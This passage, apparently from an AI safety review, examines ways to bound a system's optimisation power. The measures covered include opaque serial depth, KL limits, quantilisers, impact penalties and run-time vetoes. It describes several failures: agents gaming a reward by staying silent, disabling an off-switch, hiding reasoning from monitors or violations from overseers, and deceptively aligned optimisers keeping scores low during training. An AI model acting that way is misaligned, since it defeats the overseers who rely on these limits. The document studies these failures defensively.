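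### Whether gradient descent selects for search

These arguments assume a training process that prefers short or fast programs. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that ordinary deep learning has little preference for either. Deep learning fixes a budget in advance, for example 50 serial steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and looks for the parameters that perform best within it. Training doesn't reward a network for leaving part of the budget unused, and search uses computation that could go into a better set of heuristics. The post therefore predicts a "diffuse bundle of heuristics", or something else that people have no good intuitions about.

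The post allows for exceptions. Search might still outperform heuristics in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Future training methods might also introduce a bottleneck like the genome. The argument covers only processes that evaluate many candidates before choosing one. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference, without considering alternatives. Gradient descent might well produce much more sophisticated controllers of that kind.

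The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to this definition of search. He defines search as any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. Trying every option is the crudest version. People solving hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and consider few complete solutions. The author replied that considering only a few dozen possibilities isn't very search-like. The disagreement is partly about a word, but it matters for setting a limit. If general problem-solving can work with so few candidates, a budget too small for brute force could still allow a strong optimiser.

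*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, uses a different distinction. A direct optimiser solves each problem $x$ when it arrives, by looking for the answer $y$ with the lowest loss $L$. An amortised optimiser learns from solved examples, adjusting the parameters $\theta$ of a function $f_\theta$ until its outputs are close to the known solutions, with $d$ measuring the error:

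$$y^*(x) = \arg\min_y L(x, y), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[d\big(f_\theta(x),\, y^*(x)\big)\right].$$

After training, the amortised optimiser answers a new problem by computing $f_{\theta^*}(x)$ once. A chess program that relies on tree search needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while an amortised one needs millions of games to learn from but then picks its moves with little computation. Many systems combine the two, such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which used learned estimates to guide a tree search.

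A cap on computation at run time limits a direct optimiser much more than an amortised one, which did its optimising during training. The policy network in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned by imitating the results of a tree search and can suggest a move without one. A strict time limit would not affect that ability. According to the Conjecture post, amortised systems are nevertheless safer, because their behaviour should stay close to their training data, while a direct optimiser with enough computation can do something entirely new. If so, a time limit could make a system safer by changing how it works, even without making it much weaker.

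In these terms, a learned optimiser is a direct optimiser that training has built inside an amortised one. According to the post, this is hard to fit into a single forward pass, which has a fixed length and can't loop or branch as a tree search does. It isn't impossible, since language models can learn to solve linear regression problems given in their input, possibly with an internal procedure resembling gradient descent.

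Models trained to reason at length weaken both posts' case against learned search. Before answering, they write a chain of thought, a sequence of intermediate steps in text, which provides the loop that the layers lack. Developers reward the model when this reasoning leads to a correct answer. The argument from a fixed budget depends on every step of search taking computation away from something else, but a model that can write another thousand tokens has no fixed budget. This removes much of the reason to expect that reasoning models don't search, though it doesn't prove that they do.

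### One forward pass and a whole system

A limit on one forward pass doesn't carry over to a system that makes many passes. If a model has 60 layers and writes 10,000 tokens, a result can pass through up to 600,000 layers in sequence, because each token becomes input to the next pass. Stored intermediate results, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to allow for search, weaken the implicit penalty on time in the same way.

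*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) reviews results from complexity theory about transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what a shallow circuit can. Depending on the assumptions, the circuit's depth either stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If widely believed conjectures hold, some problems that an ordinary program solves in polynomial time are too hard for any such circuit of reasonable size. One of them is planning in a Markov decision process, the kind of environment used to define POWER. Writing down intermediate steps removes this limit, because the number of serial steps then grows with the length of the text.

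These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't determine which plans a given model can make about a particular situation in one pass. They also don't rule out heuristics that work on most of the cases a model encounters, and an amortised optimiser needs only such heuristics.

A designer who wants to limit total computation has to cap the whole system, including the tokens it writes, the notes it stores and the other models it can call. A cap on reasoning tokens is simple to impose, and researchers have experimented with such caps, but it takes away the extra steps that make these models useful. The alternative is to let the model reason at any length in readable text and limit only the computation that does not appear in that text.

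### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call this hidden part opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of computing steps that doesn't pass through something people can read. To define it, they first treat a network as a circuit whose gates each perform one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a function to one. The depth of a network $f_\theta$ is then

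$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{Length}(P).$$

Here $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute the same function and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. Taking the minimum keeps the result from depending on how a programmer divided the network into layers. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a giant lookup table would make almost everything look shallow. To measure opaque depth, the designer marks the readable points in the computation, such as the tokens, and takes the greatest depth between them.

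A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a serial depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a function to each result, for a depth of 2. In the second, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights, adds the products in pairs over two rounds and applies a function, which adds 4. The output needs one round of multiplication and two rounds of addition, which adds 3.

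Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. An upper bound suits a safety limit because if it is below the permitted value, so is the true depth. The calculation requires only the architecture, so a developer can do it before training starts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand and also wrote a program that calculates them in seconds, with results about 28% higher.

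| Model | Upper bound by hand | Upper bound by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The figures are for the longest input each model accepts. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters rises 27-fold and the depth less than threefold. The program gave a depth of only 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. That model uses about 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this result as a sign that such models are shallower than ordinary ones. But they calculated it for a much shorter input, and the model's 28 layers probably explain much of the low figure.

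A long chain of thought has the same opaque depth as its last and deepest forward pass. Inside a transformer, information can move from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. It can return to the first layer only through a token that the model has written, which people can read. Other designs allow further routes. In this table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width of each layer, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps.

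| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable reasoning | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Transformer that reasons in unreadable internal states | $L \, T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

### Deciding what counts as readable

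The choice of readable points can change the measured serial depth a thousandfold. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule than Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A point counts as readable only if the model initially learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. Developers also must not have added new symbols or continuous values to the possible outputs, changed the model to treat those outputs as some other kind of data, or trained the model by sending gradients back through those points. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are allowed.

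For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and an input of $S$ tokens, their measure comes to roughly

$$L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right).$$

A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens has a serial depth of about 5,160. Doubling the width adds only 240, while doubling the number of layers doubles the serial depth.

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source reasoning model with a serial depth above 17,000 and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the computation graph of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were shallower than GPT-4.

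Designs that reason in internal states would far exceed this range. In COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, the model feeds its final hidden state back into its first layer instead of writing a token. After 1,000 such steps, its opaque depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before each token, multiply the depth by the number of loops.

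One disputed case is DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds, passing continuous internal values from one round to the next. Sheffield and colleagues count those values as unreadable and rate the model as deep. Engels, McDougall and colleagues, in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), believe it keeps most of the transparency of ordinary chain of thought, though they warn that later such models may not. Sheffield and colleagues accept that researchers can often interpret the internal values, but doubt this will work as well for larger models.

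### How much power a shallow system can have

A parallel search needs little serial depth. To pick the best of about a million candidates, a circuit can evaluate them all at once and compare the results in pairs, which takes 20 rounds and amounts to 20 bits of selection. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, and so the size of the circuit, but adds only one round of comparison. A depth limit of several thousand would not prevent such a search, so a limit on depth should be combined with a limit on total operations.

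Sheffield and colleagues expect the most worrying projects, such as a model secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company, to require a long sequence of reasoning to develop and revise a strategy. In a system with low opaque depth, much of that reasoning would have to appear in the text, where a monitor could catch it. A limit on opaque depth therefore works only if somebody reads the text and acts on it.

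It also works only if the text means what it seems to mean. If a model's written reasoning turns into gibberish during ordinary training, the measured depth doesn't change. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted a number developers could settle in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in principle hide computation undetectably in innocent-looking text. They also cite tests in which models that needed their chain of thought to do a task struggled to evade a monitor.

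Training can also fit more reasoning into the same depth. Some researchers teach models to carry out several steps of a chain of thought within one forward pass. The model can then do more without writing anything down, but its depth, as Sheffield and colleagues define it, is unchanged because the architecture and the possible outputs are the same. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend tracking depth alongside direct tests of what models can do without written reasoning. These tests come closer to measuring the ability that matters, but developers can run them only on a model that already exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers work to elicit the ability.

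## Limits on behaviour: divergence from a trusted policy and impact on the world

A designer can also limit what a system does by comparing its actions with those of a trusted policy or by estimating how much they change the world. Neither method requires looking inside the network, so both apply whether the behaviour comes from search or from learned heuristics. However, past behaviour may not show what a network would do in a new situation.

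### KL divergence

The usual measure of departure from a reference policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the reference policy $\beta$ takes action $a$ with probability $\beta(a)$, and the policy under the limit takes it with probability $\pi(a)$, the divergence in bits is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log_2 \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

Suppose the reference policy is a driver who takes either of two routes with equal probability. A policy that takes the faster route 90% of the time diverges from the driver by 0.53 bits, and one that always takes it diverges by 1 bit. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, explain the divergence of a policy $\pi$ as the evidence an observer gains, on average, from watching $\pi$ act, that the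 policy acting is $\pi$ and not the reference. Over many steps, the total divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Suppose the reference policy $\beta$ never deletes files and the new policy $\pi$ deletes them one time in a hundred. $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta)$ is infinite, because $\pi$ does something that $\beta$ never does. $\text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \pi)$ is only 0.014 bits, because everything $\beta$ does is almost as likely under $\pi$. A safety limit therefore needs $\pi$ first, which is the order developers commonly use when fine-tuning language models by reinforcement learning.

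The same number of bits can also allow very different behaviour, depending on the reference policy. A policy that types random letters is harmless, but typing any particular ten-letter word diverges from it by 47 bits. If the reference is a model of English text, producing the same word might take only a few bits. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that pursue a flawed objective, and set out conditions under which random behaviour is safe because catastrophe takes competence. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over. They prove that, under those conditions, constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. This gives some hope that a safe and useful bound exists, but a designer would still have to find it.

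### Quantilisers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser as an alternative to an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's actions by a utility function and samples at random from the best fraction $q$ of them. The fraction refers to probability under the reference policy, not to the number of actions. If the reference is a model of human behaviour and $q$ is 0.01, the quantiliser does the kind of thing a person would do on the best one occasion in a hundred, as measured by the utility function.

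Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact definition. An action above the cut-off gets its reference probability divided by $q$, and an action below it gets zero. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left.) No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If $c(a)$ is the cost of an action, which is never negative, it follows that

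$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\beta(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[c].$$

If the reference policy has an expected cost of 0.001 and $q$ is 0.01, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 0.1. Suppose a disaster has a cost of 1 and one reference action in a thousand causes one. In the worst case, all of those actions rank in the top hundredth. They then make up a tenth of it, so the quantiliser causes a disaster one time in ten.

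The quantiliser's divergence from the reference policy is $\log_2(1/q)$, or about 6.6 bits for $q = 0.01$. This matches Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, under which every action this quantiliser can take scores at least 6.6 bits if the reference policy is the default distribution.

For a learned optimiser, the most useful feature of the guarantee is that it holds for any utility function. The proof uses only the fact that no action becomes more than 100 times as likely. Even if the utility function ranked the most harmful actions highest, the expected cost would rise at most a hundredfold.

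A limit on KL divergence alone gives a weaker assurance, because it constrains an average over actions rather than each action. If the reference policy chooses an action once in a million times, the quantiliser can choose it at most once in 10,000 times. A policy limited only by a KL divergence of at most 6.6 bits can choose it 38% of the time.

One reply in the forum thread *explained simply quantilizers* calls a second theorem the important part of Taylor's work. It shows that a designer who knows nothing about the costs, except that the reference policy keeps them low on average, can't do better than to quantilise. Carey shows how much this depends on the hidden effects of actions being only costs. Suppose actions can also have hidden benefits of up to 0.01 each, while the reference policy's average hidden loss is still 0.001. The other 99% of its actions may all have that benefit and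 so offset much larger losses in the top 1%. The guaranteed ceiling on the quantiliser's expected loss then rises from 0.1 to 1.09. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only plain imitation of the reference policy has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, such as one that rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The quantilisers learned from the human demonstrations that scored best on the flawed reward. On the true score, they beat agents that maximised the flawed reward in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, at $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

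A designer can approximate a quantiliser by sampling $N$ actions from the reference policy and taking the best. Each action $a$ is chosen with probability at most $N\beta(a)$, so the expected cost is at most $N$ times that of the reference policy. Training a network to quantilise by itself is harder, and one contributor called it an open problem in the comments under a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought.

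MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper, *New paper: "Quantilizers"*, mentions that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Increases in probability multiply across decisions. An agent that quantilises ten successive decisions at $q = 0.1$ can make a particular sequence of actions $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the reference policy, even though each decision makes any action at most ten times as likely. The designer therefore has to set $q$ for the whole plan, and sampling whole plans is much harder than sampling single actions.

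The announcement also discusses whether a quantiliser might hand its work to a maximiser, since a maximiser would score well. This is unlikely if the reference policy almost never builds maximisers, because the quantiliser can raise that probability by a factor of at most $1/q$. The argument is sound for a reference based on ordinary human behaviour, but it would be weaker if the reference were a model of AI engineers.

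### Deciding how hard to optimise

Taylor's guarantee bounds the expected cost for a given $q$, but the designer must still choose $q$ and may not know the reference policy's expected cost or how much cost is acceptable. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft Optimization Makes the Value Target Bigger* proposes deriving $q$ from the reliability of the utility function. Soft optimisation methods deliberately stop short of the highest-scoring option because the policy with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value is overestimated, and stronger selection favours such errors more.

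The simplest version treats the error as the cost. Let $V$ be the estimated value of a policy and $V_{\text{true}}$ its real value, and suppose that the two differ by at most $k$ on average under the reference policy. A designer could check this on examples that were not part of the training data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[V_{\text{true}}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[V] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

A smaller $q$ raises the first term but makes the second worse. Suppose, for example, the reference policy's estimated values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $k = 0.02$.

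| $q$ | Divergence in bits | Estimated value | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 0.975 | 0.575 |
| 0.02 | 5.6 | 0.99 | none |

The best choice is $q = 0.2$. If the designer improves the estimate until $k$ is 0.005, the best choice falls to 0.1, with a guaranteed value of 0.9. This peak is a worst-case analogue of the hacking threshold in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), past which more optimisation brings no gain in true reward.

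Gillen's own version replaces the single estimate with a probability distribution over utility functions. A bound on how badly that distribution fits under the reference policy determines a set $G(p)$ of utility functions that might be the true one. The set grows as the chosen distribution over policies, $p$, moves away from the reference. The agent then picks the $p$ that does best in the worst case:

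$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \min_{V \in G(p)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\left[V(\pi)\right].$$

The solution is often a quantiliser. Some versions also leave out the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy to rely on.

One commenter replied that nearly every way of restraining an optimiser, including a KL penalty, is the best solution to some worst-case problem of this kind, so the useful question is which restraint matches the problem designers want to solve. Gillen agreed, but argued that selection for upward errors is that problem, and that his method sets the limit from data, whereas others guess it. Another commenter said that people will always be tempted to let the agent optimise a little more, and may not notice the threshold until they have crossed it. Gillen hoped that a limit with a theoretical basis would be harder to tamper with.

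This method suits a system whose utility function the designer supplies. With a learned optimiser, the factor of $1/q$ still holds, but nobody can calculate the best $q$ without knowing how large the error is.

### When the trusted policy is an imitation

Nobody knows the exact probabilities with which a careful person would take each possible action, so in practice the reference is a model that has learned to imitate people, such as a language model before any reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the standard method for training an imitator, which minimises $\text{KL}(\text{expert} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ over the situations that the expert encountered. A safety limit needs the two arguments in the opposite order. The standard method also allows the imitator to make large errors in situations that the expert never encountered.

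In the earlier example of deleting files, suppose the trusted policy never deletes files and its imitator does so one time in a hundred. The imitator is excellent by the measure used in training, with an error of 0.014 bits. A new policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted policy. Quantilisers are no safer, because their bound on expected harm is a multiple of the imitator's expected harm, not the trusted policy's.

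Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator, which mixes the predictions of every possible computer program. A program loses half its weight for each extra bit of length, and programs that predict the human demonstrations badly lose weight as well. Let $K$ stand for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Suppose that some event $E$ occurs for the first time, after a history $h$. For any value $v$ below the best that any policy could achieve, there is a policy $\pi$ that does better than $v$ by the utility function $U$ and whose divergence from the imitator $\xi$, in bits, is at most

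$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)).$$

Here $d$ is a small constant that covers the search code, and the last term covers a number the search takes as input.

The proof pairs each program that predicts people with a second program that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then follows the near-optimal policy. The second program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its initial weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. Data from before $E$ cannot distinguish the two, so when $E$ happens, the imitator still assigns a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to a switch to the near-optimal policy. An agent that makes this switch therefore diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits in total.

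If $\Delta$ were 200, for example, a limit of 0.1 bits per token would permit 1,000 bits over 10,000 tokens, which is more than enough for the switch. More training data hardly helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. When the utility function is flawed and near-optimal behaviour is dangerous, only a fairly tight limit on total divergence over the whole lifetime works.

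This imitator isn't computable, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. An automatic classifier rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The student and the reference policy were both Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, before any fine-tuning. The agent's architecture kept its total divergence from the reference policy below a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

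With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward each time. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, silence was the obvious continuation of the transcript, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it behaved in much the same way but less reliably.

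Diverging by 10 nats is roughly equivalent to selecting an event with odds of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly meets remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent probably stayed within its budget relative to the model but exceeded it relative to the people whose text the model had learned from. Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget didn't make the silences less frequent, and with 20 nats it made them more frequent. Designers should therefore monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

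The experiment confirms that an agent can redirect an imitator into simple, non-human behaviour with little KL divergence. But it covers only one toy task, and Cohen and colleagues say the agent's silence doesn't test their claim that near-optimal policies are simple. They don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. Total variation distance would be worse, because it adds up differences in probability without regard to ratios. A limit of 0.1 on it lets an agent give a 10% probability to an action that even a perfect reference policy would never take.

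Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. As long as the set includes the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so a policy within the divergence budget relative to the imitator is also within it relative to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator. They also expect the limit to hold back superhuman performance, and the system would sometimes have to stop and wait for a person to answer.

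### Attainable utility preservation

Divergence from a reference policy measures how unusual an action is, but many unusual actions are harmless. Humming a strange tune and disabling an alarm may be equally improbable under that policy. An impact measure is meant to distinguish them by their consequences.

The best-developed example is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the observation that an action with large side effects usually changes how well the agent could pursue many other goals. A broken vase matters to every goal that involves vases. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which the agent is not supposed to pursue. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward that the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and pursued $R_i$ from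 then on. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator is the penalty, which adds up how far the action moves each auxiliary value from where inaction would leave it. The denominator scales the penalty so that it does not depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. $R$ is the task reward, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it the agent has to gain to justify a given impact.

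Suppose two auxiliary goals have attainable values of 4 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 3 and 8 if it acts. The penalty is 1 + 2 = 3 and the scale is 10, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the action's reward falls by 0.15. AUP counts both the loss and the gain, whereas Turner's POWER would average the attainable values, which could let a gain on one goal cancel a loss on another.

The measure penalises gains as well as losses because an agent about to be shut down would gain on nearly every goal by preventing the shutdown. If the measure counted only losses, the agent could avoid shutdown without penalty.

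AUP is a penalty, but a designer could turn it into a bound by forbidding any action whose scaled penalty exceeds $b$. The designer would also need to bound the sum of the scaled penalties over a whole run, because an agent could otherwise gain a great deal of influence through small steps that are each within the limit.

### How the default and the auxiliary goals change the score

An impact is a difference from some default, and a badly chosen default can reward strange behaviour. Turner and colleagues compare three defaults. If the default is the state of the world at the start, the agent is penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and so has a reason to prevent them. If the default is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back,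 to match the default world in which the vase breaks. They choose instead to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The saved vase then becomes part of the new default, so the robot has no reason to break it.

This choice can miss delayed effects. Suppose people will switch an agent off in two steps unless it disables the switch, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With a discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch now gives an attainable value of 250. Doing nothing now gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the action's real effect is to keep the agent on, which is worth 250. Turner and colleagues correct this by simulating several steps of inaction after each option, but the correction depends on how accurate the agent's model of the world is.

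Doing nothing isn't always safe. A self-driving car that stops controlling itself on a motorway will crash, so steering normally has an enormous impact if doing nothing is the default. One alternative is to make a person's decision the default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for an agent that can hand any decision to a human. Kosoy judges the agent's performance against the expected result of handing over every decision.

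The score also depends on which auxiliary goals are in the set. In the numerical example, adding a third goal that is worth 10 by default and unaffected by the action would double the scale and halve the penalty without changing anything in the world. If the set contains only goals about vases, spilled paint gets a low score. Turner and colleagues found that even a handful of randomly generated goals could prevent side effects in small grid worlds, where one blocked square interferes with many goals at once. But in a world with millions of independent details, random goals might rarely involve the details that people care about.

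AUP also requires the agent to learn the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that this kind of measure works only in simple environments that the agent can observe completely. Later work avoids the difficulty by replacing attainable values with scores from outside evaluators, but the penalty then measures how differently the evaluators rate two actions rather than what the agent could achieve.

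### Whether a learned optimiser inherits the limit

A learned optimiser's mesa-objective may leave out a KL or AUP penalty used in training. A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* considered this the hardest hurdle, and it applies to every proxy that a designer measures from behaviour.

A low average divergence can hide large divergences on rare inputs. If a model diverges from its reference by 50 bits on one input in 10,000 and matches it exactly on the rest, its average divergence is 0.005 bits. If it diverges only on inputs absent from training, the measured divergence is zero. AUP has the same weakness, since an agent trained in a room full of vases may have learned only to leave vases alone, not to preserve attainable values in general. A deceptively aligned optimiser would also keep either score low during training.

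Barnett replied by proposing to build the limit into the inner search. A developer might write the search by hand, let training supply only the reward function $R$, and have the search maximise $R$ minus the AUP penalty. The penalty would then apply to whatever objective training finds. But Turner and colleagues showed that multiplying $R$ by some factor leaves the agent's best policy unchanged only if $\lambda$ rises by the same factor, so training could weaken the penalty by settling on a larger reward function. One ten times as large would have the same effect as cutting $\lambda$ to a tenth. Restricting $R$ to a fixed range would prevent this, as would replacing the penalty with a hard bound. The network that computes $R$ might also contain a search of its own, which the penalty wouldn't cover.

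The alternative is to enforce the limit from outside while the system runs. Cohen and colleagues did this in their experiment after finding that the usual penalty failed to restrain the agent once a strategy earned enough reward. Their architecture takes the budget as an input and cannot produce a policy that exceeds it. The limit holds on unfamiliar inputs too, provided that the reference model runs alongside and supplies its probabilities.

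Sampling is a simpler way to enforce a limit. The system draws 100 actions from the reference policy, and the learned optimiser picks one, using any criterion and any amount of search. Because it can pick only from those 100, its expected cost is at most 100 times the reference policy's, whatever the mesa-objective is. This is close to the original proposal with a limit of 6.6 bits per decision. The guarantee assumes that the optimiser affects the world only through its choice and that the reference policy is trustworthy in the current situation.

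A run-time limit on impact can be a veto. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training networks to care for others, contrasts this with AUP, which adds protection as an extra reward. In the paper's design, a constraint first removes the actions that would harm the recipient of care, however much reward they would bring, and the agent then chooses among the rest according to its objective.

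Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep a penalty but apply it from outside and adjust it as the system runs. Several overseers, which may be weaker models, score each action that the agent proposes. The penalty $\Delta(s,a)$ adds up how far those scores differ from the scores of a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. The system takes the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda_t \Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the agent's own score. It then checks whether the result was a violation and updates the multiplier:

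$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the rate of violations the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 1$, a violation raises the multiplier by 0.95 and each safe action lowers it by 0.05, so it takes 19 safe actions to reverse the increase from one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations converges to at most $\alpha$, even against an adversary, provided a large enough multiplier makes the system safe.

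That guarantee suits mistakes that people can detect and survive. The multiplier rises only after a violation, so it can't prevent the first one, even if the harm is irreversible. If an optimiser hides its violations, the system records them as safe actions and relaxes the limit.

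## What a limit costs and why a proxy can fail

A bound on any proxy can make the system less useful. The toy model of training proposed by Hubinger and colleagues gives a rough way to estimate that loss.

### The price of a bound in the toy model

In that model, training has $P$ bits of optimisation power. It spends $f(x)$ of them on building a network that can do $x$ bits of search each time it runs, and divides the rest among $N$ unrelated varieties of environment. It picks the $x$ that maximises

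$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \le P.$$

Suppose $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. If the budget allows, the best amount of search is $x = N/2$ bits. With 10 varieties that is 5 bits, so limiting search to 5 bits doesn't reduce the total. With 50 varieties it is 25 bits, and each variety gets 7.5 bits of advance tuning plus 25 of search, for a total of 32.5. Limiting search to 5 bits raises tuning to 19.5 bits per variety but lowers the total to 24.5.

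| Varieties | Best $x$ without a bound | Total without a bound | Total with a bound of 5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 102.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 53.75 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 25 | 32.5 | 24.5 | 8 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 14.75 | 16.9 |

The number of bits lost again grows with the variety of tasks, but it also depends heavily on how far the bound is from the value training would have reached without it. Until the budget runs out, a bound $b$ below $N/2$ loses $(N/2 - b)^2/N$ bits. With 50 varieties, a bound of 20 loses only half a bit, because the benefit of the last few bits of search barely exceeds what training gives up for them.

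These figures depend on some strong assumptions. If $f$ were steeper than the illustrative $x^2$, search would take more bits and a bound would lose fewer. Hubinger and colleagues assume that $f$ doesn't depend on $N$, reasoning that a search procedure looks much the same whatever it searches. They also admit that $N$ is vague. Mazes with the same layout and different furniture could count as one variety or as thousands. If varieties are similar, tuning for one helps with the others, and a bound loses fewer bits than the table indicates. The model also counts tuning and search as equally useful, but the network's search optimises for the mesa-objective, so the designer may be better off without some of the lost bits.

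### How measurement error uses up latitude

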